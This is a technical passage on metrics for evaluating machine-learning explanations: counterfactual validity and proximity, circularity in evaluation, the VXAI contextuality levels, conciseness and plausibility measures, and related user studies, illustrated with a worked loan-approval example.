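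Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti that support this concern about relying on agreement. Rule-based explanations missed some of the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and attribution methods omitted relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

For surrogates made of rules, *overlap* measures redundancy, either by how often several rules cover the same input or by how many rules have the same or very similar conditions. Lower overlap is supposed to make a set of rules easier to read. Two rules that cover the same applicant are only redundant if both output "approve", but if one outputs "reject", the reader cannot tell what the surrogate predicts. Counting overlap separately for rules with the same output and rules with different outputs distinguishes these cases.

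Another metric breaks a rule's conditions and checks whether the model's output changes. The bank's rule covers the applicant (2, 1, 1), where f is 8. Setting *b* to 0 breaks the rule, but f only falls to 6, so the bank still approves. The condition on *b* was therefore unnecessary for this applicant.

### Metrics for concepts

*Sufficiency* is the only metric that applies only to concepts. It measures whether the concepts in an explanation are enough to determine the model's output. Dembinsky and colleagues describe two versions. Yeh and colleagues (2020) train a second model to reconstruct the original model's internal activations from the concept scores, then measure how accurate the predictions are when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) collect other inputs with the same explanation and calculate the fraction that have the same prediction.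 For example, suppose an explanation of a "zebra" label cites stripes and four legs. If ten other images have that explanation, and the model labels eight of them "zebra" and two "tiger", the score is 0.8.

A high score on the second version does not show that the model uses the concepts. If every duck in a set of photographs is on water, "water" may predict the label "duck" perfectly even if the model relies only on beaks. The weakness of the first version is that a powerful second model might extract information from the concept scores that no human reader could.

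*Significance tests* check whether a concept matters more to the model than random concepts do, since almost any pattern might appear relevant. The evaluator measures the average relevance or activation of many random concepts and tests whether the proposed concept scores significantly higher. Passing is weak evidence when researchers try many concepts, because about 5% of irrelevant ones would pass at the usual 5% threshold. A concept that passes may also have little influence on the output, since a significant difference can be small.

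Researchers also adapt metrics designed for attributions. For example, they can suppress a concept in the model's internal activations and see how the output changes, much as they would remove patches from an image to test an attribution.

### Metrics for counterfactuals

Suppose the bank rejects the applicant (1, 0, 1), for whom f is 3, and approval still requires 4. The table compares four possible counterfactuals. It lists two common measures of distance, the sum of the sizes of the changes and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

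| Change | New output | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise *b* to 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raise *a* to 4/3 (about 1.33) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Raise *a* to 1.2 and *b* to 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Raise *c* to 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Validity* is the share of counterfactuals that produce the desired output. The first three of the four do, so validity here is 75%. VXAI treats this as a test of faithfulness, and Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are always truthful because they report the model's actual outputs. This is true of valid counterfactuals, but they give limited information. For example, "You would be approved if *a* were 4/3" is correct but leaves out that *b* matters too.

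*Proximity* is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual. Raising *a* alone gives the smallest sum of changes, but raising both features gives the smallest straight-line distance. Proximity also depends on the features' units. Mothilal and colleagues divide each change by how much the feature typically deviates from its median in the training data. If that deviation were 0.2 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the change to *a* would count as 1.67 and the change to *b* as 1, so raising *b* would be the smaller change.

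*Sparsity* is the number or share of features changed, and lower is better. *DiCoFlex* (2025) also uses a version that ignores changes of less than 5% of a numerical feature's range. This avoids counting trivial adjustments, but it can also ignore changes that reverse the decision. If *a* and *b* each ranged from 0 to 5, the threshold would be 0.25, so the counterfactual that raises both by 0.2 would count as changing nothing.

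An average over successful counterfactuals can hide failures, so proximity scores mean little without validity scores. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. One method, AReS, looks for a single change that would work for everybody. Its valid counterfactuals were comparatively close to the original inputs, but on a census dataset only 17% of its counterfactuals were valid.

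*Closeness to real data* is how realistic the counterfactual is. Many papers call it "plausibility", although it is judged against the training data and not directly against people's expectations. For example, if *a* were the number of loans an applicant had repaid, a value of 4/3 would be impossible. A common metric is the counterfactual's average distance to the nearest training examples. Other metrics estimate how probable the counterfactual is under the distribution of the data, or whether it is an outlier. Others use autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct one kind of data, on the assumption that they reconstruct unrealistic inputs badly.

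*Diversity* applies when a method offers several counterfactuals, because a person who cannot follow one suggestion may be able to follow another. The simplest metric is their average distance from each other. Mothilal and colleagues use a determinant, which for two counterfactuals at distance *d* is

1 − 1/(1 + d)²

Raising *b* to 0.5 and raising *a* to 4/3 are 0.83 apart by the sum of changes, which gives a diversity of 0.70. Raising *b* to 0.5 and raising it to 0.6 are 0.1 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.17, and two identical suggestions would score zero.

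*Actionability* is whether the person could make the suggested change. In VXAI, it is usually measured as the share of counterfactuals that respect every constraint, such as a fixed age or a maximum income. If the applicant cannot change *a*, raising *b* alone is the only acceptable option, although it was the worst of the three valid options by both unscaled distances. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) uses the same name for the number of changes among features that the user has listed. If the user listed only *b*, raising *b* alone and raising both would each count as one change, even though the second also requires an impossible change to *a*.

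Constraints on single features also don't rule out impossible combinations of changes. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of telling someone to get a higher degree and become younger. They also point out that counterfactuals that change race or gender can expose a biased model. An auditor may therefore want counterfactuals that an actionability metric rejects.

No method in the comparison by Furman and colleagues was best on every measure. Among methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, changed the fewest features. Both produced less realistic results than some others. Stefanowski describes handling such conflicts by collecting counterfactuals from several methods and discarding any that another matches or beats on every criterion. In the example, this would discard raising *b* if the criteria were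 the two distances and the number of features, but keep it if actionability were added.

### Circularity in counterfactual evaluation

Many counterfactual methods search for the input that does best on the same measures that researchers later use to evaluate them. An influential method by Wachter and colleagues (2017) looks for the counterfactual *c* that minimises

yloss(f(c), y) + |x − c|

where *x* is the original input and *y* the desired output. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output and the second is the distance from the original, so the method directly pursues validity and proximity. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), the method likewise optimises validity and similarity to the original input, and both are among the evaluation metrics. Stefanowski observes that papers introducing new methods generally report better results than earlier methods on selected metrics.

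Dembinsky and colleagues' warning about optimised metrics, an application of Goodhart's law, covers this practice. A measured distance of 0.33 is still correct, however the method found the change. But if one method minimises distance and another aims for realism, comparing their distances mostly shows which one was designed to minimise distance. A short distance is also weaker evidence that the change is meaningful when the method minimises distance, because the search may find tiny changes that exploit quirks of the model.

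Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, show this with images. In one example, where the goal was to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9, an altered image that still looked like a 7 had a distance score about ten times better than one that looked like a 9. Across the test set of digits, Wachter and colleagues' method had an average distance of 16, against 99 for a method that generates realistic images.

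Hvilshøj and colleagues propose checking counterfactuals with a second classifier, called an oracle. They assume that changes exploiting one model's quirks will rarely fool another. In one of their two set-ups, the oracle agreed with the first classifier on 73% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method and 93% of those from the image generator. The image generator was the researchers' own method and explained a different network, so the result is better evidence about the metrics than about which method is better.

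The oracle has a drawback as a test of faithfulness. If an imperceptible change reverses the model's decision, a counterfactual that shows this is faithful to the model and may be just what a developer needs to know. It would still score lower on the oracle check because another model behaves differently. VXAI classifies the oracle check mainly under plausibility, which seems right.

A shared benchmark does not remove the circularity. Furman and colleagues score realism with a type of neural network that estimates how probable an input is. They use the same type of network for the counterfactual methods that need such an estimate, including PPCEF, which scored highly on realism. PPCEF may well produce realistic counterfactuals, but this score is not independent evidence that it does.

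Evaluating counterfactuals with a different formula from the one used to generate them helps only a little if both measure much the same property. Mothilal and colleagues optimise the determinant described above but evaluate diversity by average distance, and both increase as the counterfactuals spread out. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most counterfactual metrics other than validity and sparsity rely on a distance function, and that researchers usually default to the same generic distances to generate and evaluate counterfactuals.

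Surrogates have a milder form of the problem. They are also trained to agree with the model, but an evaluator can measure agreement on inputs held out of their training. Holding back data does not help with counterfactual methods that run a new search for each input, because they optimise the measure on the test cases too. The evaluator needs a different check for these methods, such as the nearest-counterfactual classifier that Mothilal and colleagues compared with LIME.

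Another independent check is to compare metrics with people's ratings. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as understandability and plausibility. They compared these ratings with seven metrics, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric correlated significantly with the overall rating, at 0.31. It measures whether a counterfactual is closer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size, and some metrics had correlations in opposite directions for different datasets. Combining metrics did not reliably predict the ratings either.

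The study was large enough to detect only strong relationships within each dataset. All the counterfactuals also came from one method that already favours small, realistic changes, so there may have been too few bad ones for the metrics to detect. Even so, the results give little reason to expect people to find a counterfactual satisfactory because it scores well on distance or sparsity.

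## Why do context-free and context-dependent metrics answer different questions?

Contextuality, the third part of the VXAI classification, sorts metrics by how much they depend on the model and the data. For example, if a bank's model rejects an applicant, anyone with the applicant's details and a suggested counterfactual can count how many features it changes. To find out whether those changes would lead to approval, they have to run the model on the counterfactual.

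### The five levels

Dembinsky and colleagues define five levels and assign each of their 41 groups of metrics to one of them.

| Level | What the metric does | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Explanation only | Scores the explanation, sometimes against the input, without using the model | Counting the features in an attribution | 13 |
| II. Model observed | Uses the model's outputs or internal activations | Checking that a counterfactual gets the desired output | 13 |
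| III. Input changed | Alters the input and records how the output or explanation changes | Removing image patches in order of importance | 7 |
| IV. Model changed | Alters or retrains the model | Scrambling a network's parameters | 6 |
| V. Specially prepared data or model | Needs data with known answers or a model with known workings | Comparing an attribution with a linear model's weights | 2 |

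Level I metrics are *context-free*, and those at Levels II to V are *context-dependent*. A metric at a higher level requires more context but is not necessarily better.

Dembinsky and colleagues also divide the levels into two blocks. Metrics at Levels I to III are *in situ* ("in place") because they judge a particular explanation of a particular output from the actual model. Metrics at Levels IV and V are *ex situ* ("off-site") because they judge the explanation method under altered conditions. The researchers write that ex situ metrics can compare methods in general, but only in situ metrics provide information about the explanation at hand.

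Level IV tests can also evaluate a particular explanation. If an evaluator scrambles a network's parameters and the heatmap for a photograph stays the same, that heatmap does not depend on what the network learned. In another Level IV test, the evaluator removes the training points that an explanation identifies as influential, retrains the model and measures how the error changes on the input being explained, although the retrained model is different from the original.

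### Why a context-free score cannot measure faithfulness

A Level I metric calculates a score, S(x, e), from the input *x* and the explanation *e*. Some Level I metrics also use the training data, for example to find how far a counterfactual is from the nearest real case, but none takes the model as an input. Replacing the model while keeping everything else the same therefore cannot change the score.

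Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so an explanation may be faithful to one model and unfaithful to another. No Level I score can measure faithfulness by itself, because S(x, e) is the same for both models.

For the two models used earlier, f = 3a + 2b and g = 3a + 2c, the attribution A = (3, 2, 0) at (1, 1, 1) is correct for f but wrong for g. Any Level I metric gives A the same score in both cases. For example, a metric that counts the features an attribution names gives A a score of two for either model.

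Observing the output at this one input doesn't help either. The attributions in A add up to 5, the output of both models. A Level III metric can separate them by removing the features in the order that A ranks them, resetting each to 0:

| Features removed | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| *a* | 2 | 2 |
| *a* and *b* | 0 | 2 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0 | 0 |

The average output over the three removals is 0.67 for f and 1.33 for g. Lower is better on this metric, so A scores better as an explanation of f than of g. For g, removing *c* before *b* would have given outputs of 2, 0 and 0.

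Replacing the model usually changes the explanation too, which can change its Level I score. A good method would return (3, 2, 0) for f and (3, 0, 2) for g, and these attributions could score differently. Any difference would come from the attributions themselves, not from how well they fit the models. If a faulty method swapped the two, each attribution would keep its score, so the mistake could not be detected from the scores.

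A Level I score could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness. For example, if experiments showed that scattered, noisy heatmaps are usually unfaithful, a low smoothness score would be a useful warning sign. However, those experiments would need a separate measure of faithfulness that involves the model.

The argument is not an objection to using Level I metrics for other qualities. For example, a list of ten rules has the same length whichever model it describes, so a measure of length should not depend on the model.

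### When two models differ only on unrealistic inputs

In the table above, f and g differ only after both *a* and *b* are removed, when the input is (0, 0, 1). Suppose *b* is an applicant's declared income, *c* is the income the tax office has on record, and the two have matched in every application so far. Then f and g give the same output on all the real data and differ only on inputs unlike any real application. An evaluator could keep the input realistic by removing *b* and *c* together, but the outputs of f and g would then both fall from 5 to 3.

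In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a metric should ignore how the model behaves on inputs that don't resemble the data, a principle they call "on-manifold evaluation". (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.)

One of their reasons is that someone can hide discrimination by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic, artificial inputs that many explanation methods use. Those methods would produce reassuring explanations, and metrics that also rely on artificial inputs might give those explanations high scores.

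Rawal and colleagues propose a metric called AXE that avoids artificial inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases most similar to the input on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these cases match its prediction for the input, as they should if those features are the ones that best predict the model's output. In the researchers' tests, AXE detected this kind of deception every time. By VXAI's definitions, it would belong at Level II because it observes the model's outputs without changing the input or the model.

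If *b* and *c* always matched, however, AXE could not distinguish f from g. The applicants most similar on *a* and *b* would also be the most similar on *a* and *c*, and both models would make the same predictions for them. Attribution A would therefore get the same score for each model.

Two of Rawal and colleagues' principles also conflict in this example. Under "model relativism", if two models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, a metric should favour correspondingly different explanations. The models f and g use different features, so they should get different explanations under this principle, but under on-manifold evaluation they should get the same one because they behave differently only on unrealistic inputs.

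If future applications always resemble past ones, the difference between f and g will never affect a decision. If an applicant overstates their income, however, *b* and *c* will no longer match, and the error will affect only f's output. To anticipate this, a bank needs to know which feature its model uses, and no past application would show this. The unrealistic input is informative for that purpose, but such inputs are less informative when the alteration could never occur in practice, such as replacing a dog's head with grey squares in a photograph.

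### What each level gains and costs

Level I metrics need no access to the model, so an applicant or regulator who has only the bank's letter can count the reasons in it. Most of these metrics are also quick to compute. One exception is a group that uses autoencoders to judge how realistic a counterfactual is. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that training an autoencoder for each class takes considerable computation.

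Level II metrics need the model's outputs or its internal activations. Outputs are easier to obtain, since an evaluator can check a counterfactual by running the model once, but access to the model's internals can reveal more. Someone who could read the weights of f and g would see that f ignores *c* and g ignores *b* without needing an unrealistic input, though this is harder in a large neural network.

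Level III metrics require running the model, often many times, on inputs that the evaluator has altered. Removing the cells of a 14-by-14 heatmap one at a time takes 196 runs per photograph, although removing several at once is faster. These runs show which changes to the input alter the output. An evaluator who only observes the model can mistake a feature that accompanies an output in the data for one that influences it. These metrics still test the deployed model, but it may behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones.

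Level IV metrics require permission to alter the model and often require the original training data. Scrambling parameters takes little compute, but retraining can take a great deal. Comparing five explanation methods at three levels of feature removal would mean training 15 models. The advantage of retraining is that the new model has learned from data with the features removed, so such inputs resemble its training data.

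The drawback is that retraining produces a different model from the deployed one. Suppose an evaluator removes *b* from the bank's data and retrains. Because *c* always matches *b*, the new model could learn 3a + 2c without losing accuracy. The evaluator might conclude that *b* is unimportant, which is true of the data because *c* carries the same information, but f still depends on *b*. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly note that such tests measure how informative a method's chosen features are on average, and do not directly assess the original explanation for a particular input.

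Level V metrics compare explanations with an answer known in advance, so evaluators can count errors directly. For example, they can check whether a method recovers the weights of a linear model. However, the test system may be very different from the deployed one, and success on a small linear model is limited evidence that a method will work on a large network.

### A higher level does not guarantee a response to the model

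The invariance argument shows that a metric must use the model to measure faithfulness, but a metric that does so may still discard the relevant information. Rawal and colleagues give the example of two linear models, one with feature weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Several common metrics compare an explanation with such weights, but only check whether the features have the right order or sign. The order and signs are the same in both models, so any given explanation gets the same score for each. These metrics therefore cannot detect when an explanation gets the ratio between the weights wrong.

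Some Level V metrics don't use the model in their formula. A common one compares a heatmap with a region that a person has marked, such as a box around a dog. If the heatmap and the box stay the same, replacing the model cannot change the score, so the invariance argument applies as it does at Level I. Consistent with this, Dembinsky and colleagues count comparisons with human annotations as evidence of plausibility.

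They count comparisons on synthetic data as evidence of faithfulness when the way the data were generated determines a single correct explanation. But the score may be calculated without using the model. Suppose researchers generate labels with the formula 3a + 2b, and b always equals c. Both f and g would predict every label perfectly, and attribution A would match the formula. A would therefore get full marks for both models, although it is wrong for g.

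The comparison measures faithfulness only if an accurate model must have used the intended features. Dembinsky and colleagues recognise that synthetic datasets should ideally allow only one valid explanation, and that some don't. A metric's level of contextuality therefore shows what the metric requires, but not always what can change its score. One can check this by keeping the input and the explanation fixed and asking whether a different model could change the score.

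### Which qualities sit at which levels

The table below shows how many groups fully serve each quality, according to the labels in Dembinsky and colleagues' appendix. Groups that serve two qualities are counted twice.

| Quality | I | II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plausibility | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithfulness | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
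| Continuity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conciseness appears only at Levels I and II, as expected of a quality that concerns the explanation itself. Continuity means that similar inputs or models get similar explanations, so measuring it requires a second input or model for comparison. It therefore appears only at Levels III and IV, where the evaluator changes something. Plausibility is mostly at Level I because many of its metrics compare an explanation with training data or general expectations.

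Faithfulness is the only quality that appears at every level of contextuality. Of its 18 metric groups, 10 involve changing the input or model, or preparing special data or models. This reflects how hard faithfulness is to establish, since a model's ordinary outputs may not reveal what caused them.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe the three parts of their classification as orthogonal, meaning that each is defined to record something different. The table shows, however, that quality and level are closely related in practice. It has no group of continuity metrics at Levels I or II, and there is no reason to change the model when measuring conciseness. The level is most useful for choosing among faithfulness metrics, which exist at every level.

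### Metrics at the wrong level

The two faithfulness groups at Level I seem to contradict the invariance argument. One of them appears to have been placed there by mistake. It uses *output mutual information*, which measures how much knowing an explanation reduces uncertainty about the model's output, so computing it requires that output. Yet Dembinsky and colleagues define Level I metrics as those that do not rely on the model's predictions or behaviour.

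*Input mutual information* measures how much detail from the input remains in the explanation, and a lower score means a more concise explanation. It requires only the input and the explanation, but Dembinsky and colleagues place it at Level II.

These two groups are numbers 13 and 14 in the paper's list, on either side of the boundary between Levels I and II, so swapping them would correct both errors. The framework's website describes DFKI's versions of the output and input metrics in the same terms as the paper. Where the website shows levels, they follow the paper's numbering. For instance, DFKI's *Output Coverage* gives Level I for group 12, and its *Output Similarity* gives Level II for group 16. DFKI's *Legal Notice / Impressum* names the publication as the authoritative source, so the publication's placements are the ones to check against the definitions.

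A third group of metrics placed at Level I clearly involves models. One is the oracle check for counterfactuals, which belongs at Level II or higher because it compares the original model's output with that of a specially trained second classifier. Another, by Jiang and colleagues (2023), fits the definition of Level IV because it makes small changes to the model's weights and counts the counterfactuals that remain valid in every altered version.

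Other groups of metrics also contain versions that belong at different levels. Input coverage, at Level I, is the share of inputs for which a method gives a valid explanation. For LIME, an explanation can be defined as valid if enough of the altered inputs around the original fall into the relevant classes. Checking this requires the model's outputs for those altered inputs, which is a Level III procedure.

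The rule that continuity always requires intervention also has an exception. Some metrics in the main continuity group compare the explanation for an input with those for its nearest neighbours in the data. These neighbours are real inputs, so the evaluator does not need to change anything. If such a metric uses only the inputs and their explanations, it fits the definition of Level I.

The boundary between Levels I and II is also unclear because Dembinsky and colleagues place running time and the stability of repeated runs at Level II, although neither calculation uses the model's outputs or activations. The explanation method has to use the model, but so do many methods whose explanations are scored at Level I. The definitions do not make clear whether rerunning the method counts as observing the model. This matters in practice because someone who has only a finished explanation can count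 its features but cannot time or repeat the method.

Most of these problems arise because the framework gives each group one level, even though a group may combine several procedures. Assigning a level to each procedure would be more accurate but would make the classification longer. A smaller correction would swap the levels of the two mutual information groups and move the oracle group to Level II. The five levels would then contain 12, 14, 7, 6 and 2 groups, with all five conciseness groups in Level I.

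### What remains of faithfulness at Level I

After output mutual information moves to Level II, actionability is the only Level I group that Dembinsky and colleagues fully credit with measuring faithfulness. They say its purpose is to ensure that a counterfactual makes only feasible or permitted changes, which has no evident connection to what drives the model's output.

If the bank's rejected applicant can change *c*, the earlier suggestion to raise it to 2 receives the highest actionability score, even though f ignores *c* and the bank would still reject the application. Actionability is a reasonable measure of whether advice is practical, but classifying it as a measure of faithfulness appears to be a mistake.

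Dembinsky and colleagues label one other Level I group, input contrastivity, as partially measuring faithfulness. Input contrastivity is how often different inputs get different explanations. DFKI presents it mainly as a test of plausibility, but a low score may also suggest that a method's explanations are generic and don't depend on the model.

But a method that returned random numbers would score close to 100%, because it would almost always give different inputs different attributions. A method that reported the gradient of f, which is the same at every input, would score 0% despite being perfectly faithful under Tadesse and colleagues' definition. An evaluator can tell whether identical explanations are a fault only by checking whether the model itself treats the inputs differently, which requires a context-dependent test.

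## How are conciseness, plausibility, coverage and cost measured?

Conciseness metrics mostly measure an explanation's length. For a feature attribution, length usually means the number of features a reader has to consider, and Dembinsky and colleagues list several ways to calculate it.

### Conciseness of attributions

The simplest conciseness metric counts the features with a non-zero score. Many methods give almost every feature at least a small score, so this count is often close to the total number of input features. Researchers therefore count only the features that score above a threshold, or combine the counts for many thresholds.

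Other metrics need no threshold. *Entropy* measures how evenly an attribution spreads importance over the features. If p is a feature's share of the total, ignoring signs, then

entropy = −Σ p ln p

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the importance and ln d when all d features have equal shares. For attribution A in the running example, the shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67.

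The *Gini index*, which economists use to measure income inequality, is higher when fewer features hold most of the importance. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of scores, again ignoring signs, divided by the number of features times the total score. For A, this is (1 + 3 + 2) / (3 × 5) = 0.40.

| Attribution | Non-zero features | Features above 1 | Average count over all thresholds | Entropy | Gini index |
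|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B (1, 1, 3) | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C (5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

C, which leaves out *b*, ranks first or ties for first on every metric, and the correct attribution A never ranks first. The order of A and B depends on the metric. With a threshold of 1, B looks more concise than A because B's scores for *a* and *b* drop out, leaving only the irrelevant *c*. Averaging over all thresholds from zero to the largest score makes A and B equal. Conciseness scores are therefore useful mainly for choosing between explanations that are about equally faithful.

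Entropy is also hard to compare across datasets because its maximum depends on the number of features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used it to score three explanation methods on 32 datasets. These had between 4 and 1,776 features, so their maximum entropies ranged from 1.39 to 7.48. An entropy of 1.3 would mean that importance is spread almost evenly across the features in the smallest dataset, but concentrated in very few features in the largest.

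For heatmaps, an evaluator can also compress the image and record the file size, since an image with few marked pixels usually compresses well. However, regular patterns also compress well, even when they mark many pixels. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same colour would make a tiny file but have the highest possible entropy, so it would appear very concise by file size but far from concise by entropy.

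For other types of explanation, evaluators measure a decision tree by its depth or its number of nodes or leaves, a rule set by its number of rules and the number of conditions in each, and a text by its number of words or sentences.

### Cohesion and detail

Counting features ignores their positions. Suppose two heatmaps each mark three cells in a row of five, one as 0 1 1 1 0 and the other as 1 0 1 0 1. Every metric in the table would give them the same score, but the first is easier to take in because its marked cells form a single block.

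*Cohesion* metrics measure this difference. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) use the area of the smallest box that contains every cell above a threshold, which is three cells for the first heatmap and five for the second. Saifullah and colleagues (2024) add up the differences between neighbouring cells, which gives 2 and 4. Lower scores are better on both.

Cohesion makes sense only if the features have a natural order, as pixels and moments in time do. The columns in a table of loan applications have no such order, so rearranging them would change the cohesion score without changing the explanation. Even for images, a faithful heatmap may be scattered, with two separate patches if the model recognises bicycles by their wheels, for example.

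Conciseness can also mean leaving out detail, which input mutual information measures. Suppose applicants' incomes fall into eight equally likely bands, so identifying a band takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers. An explanation that shows only whether the income is in the upper or lower four bands keeps one bit. An explanation that is identical for every applicant keeps zero bits, the best possible score.

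Nguyen and Martínez (2020) devised this metric and a second one, output mutual information, for which higher is better. If the bank approves exactly the upper half, the one-bit explanation contains everything needed to predict the decision, while the identical explanation contains nothing that helps predict it. The two scores together are much more informative than the first alone.

### Plausibility without human labels

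Some plausibility metrics need no human annotations. They check instead for properties that people would expect of any sensible explanation.

Input contrastivity measures how often different inputs get different explanations. If three applicants receive attributions A, A and C, two of the three pairs differ, so the score is 67%.

*Output contrastivity* compares explanations of different outputs for the same input, such as the heatmaps for "dog" and "car" on one photograph. Less similar explanations score better. Some researchers compare the most likely class with the least likely one, and others with a random class. This choice can affect the score, since a model may well use much of the same evidence for similar classes, such as "dog" and "wolf".

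The treatment of signs can matter even more. Suppose the bank's model uses f as its score for approval and −f for rejection. Faithful attributions would be (3, 2, 0) for approval and (−3, −2, 0) for rejection. These rank the features in opposite orders, which counts as complete contrast. But if a heatmap for the same model and method shows only the size of each attribution, the two explanations look identical and have no contrast.

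A third approach is to check whether an explanation agrees with the output of another method. Dembinsky and colleagues call this *mutual coherence* and cite 19 papers for it. Some of these papers compare several methods, while others use one trusted method as a reference. A common reference is the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution to the output over every order in which the features could be added to the baseline.

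For f at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are (3, 2, 0). The straight-line distance from them is 0 for A, 3.74 for B and 2.83 for C. Unlike the conciseness metrics, this metric ranks the correct attribution first, but only because the reference is correct. If the evaluator compared all three with two other methods that both returned B, B would rank first.

Kumar and colleagues (2020), cited by Dembinsky and colleagues, warn that methods can agree because they share a bias. The rejected applicant (1, 0, 1) is an example. Removing features one at a time and computing Shapley values both give importances of (3, 0, 0). Both methods give *b* no importance because it already equals its baseline value of 0, so removing it changes nothing. Yet raising *b* to 0.5 would get the applicant approved, which neither method shows.

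Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they rely on different assumptions, such as different baselines. For methods designed to approximate Shapley values, such as SHAP, comparison with the exact values is also a sound check, but it measures the accuracy of the approximation rather than plausibility.

### Coverage

Input coverage is the share of inputs that have a valid explanation, and what counts as valid depends on the type of explanation. A set of rules covers an input if at least one rule applies to it, and a set of examples covers an input if at least one example is similar enough to it. *Output coverage*, which applies to surrogates, is the share of possible outputs that appear in the explanation.

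The surrogate rule "approve if *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at least 0.5" applies to only one of the four applicants used earlier to test it, (1, 1, 1), so its input coverage is 25%. Its output coverage is 50% because it never predicts rejection. Adding "otherwise reject" raises both to 100%, but the rule then rejects the applicant (2, 0, 1), whom the bank approves. Its agreement with the model falls from 100% of the applicants it covers to 75%. A method can therefore look more accurate by making no prediction for difficult cases, which is a reason to report coverage and agreement together.

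### Running time and portability

Researchers usually measure running time as the number of seconds a method takes to produce an explanation for a fixed input, model and dataset on specified hardware. Some instead analyse how the number of steps grows with input size, which does not depend on the computer. For example, the direct way to calculate Shapley values runs the model on every combination of features. That takes 8 runs for three features but more than a million for 20, so a time measured on a small problem can be a poor guide to the time needed for a larger one.

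Portability, the other part of efficiency, has no metric. Dembinsky and colleagues regard it as a descriptive property of the method, since nobody can measure it on an individual explanation. Grad-CAM, for example, needs a network with convolutional layers, whereas LIME needs only a model's outputs. A count of the kinds of model a method supports would depend on how finely one divided them.

### Do shorter explanations help people?

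The argument for conciseness is that people have limited mental capacity, so it depends on evidence about people, of which there is little. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found that many did not evaluate the explanatory part of the system. A few experiments, however, have varied the length of explanations.

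Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or judge whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. Some experiments varied the length of the rule sets (2, 5 or 10 lines), and others varied the number of new concepts or how often conditions recurred. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

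In tests on two subjects, food and medicine, each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, although this effect was statistically significant for only one subject. Each new concept added about six seconds in both subjects. Repeating conditions made no significant difference. People also rated longer rule sets as harder to use, but neither length nor the other variations significantly affected their accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded many who struggled. The results suggest that a metric that counts only lines would miss much of what makes rules slow to use.

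In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a simpler model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a linear model with either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Both models predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour for those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

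People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without weights, even though following the model would have improved their estimates. Seeing the weights could also make people worse at correcting a large mistake. When the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to its price in the first two experiments.

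In the fourth experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the layout. A short explanation helped people predict the model's output, but there is no sign that it helped them decide when to trust the model.

Explanations can also be too short to help readers. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed people between 10% and 50% of the words in film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. The words were either those a model had selected as its reasons or a random selection of the same length. With 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time with the model's selection and 63% with the random one. With 40%, the model's selection was clearly better than the random one, and accuracy levelled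 off at around that point. Earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly used 10% to 30%. The experiment covered only one kind of text and one selection method.

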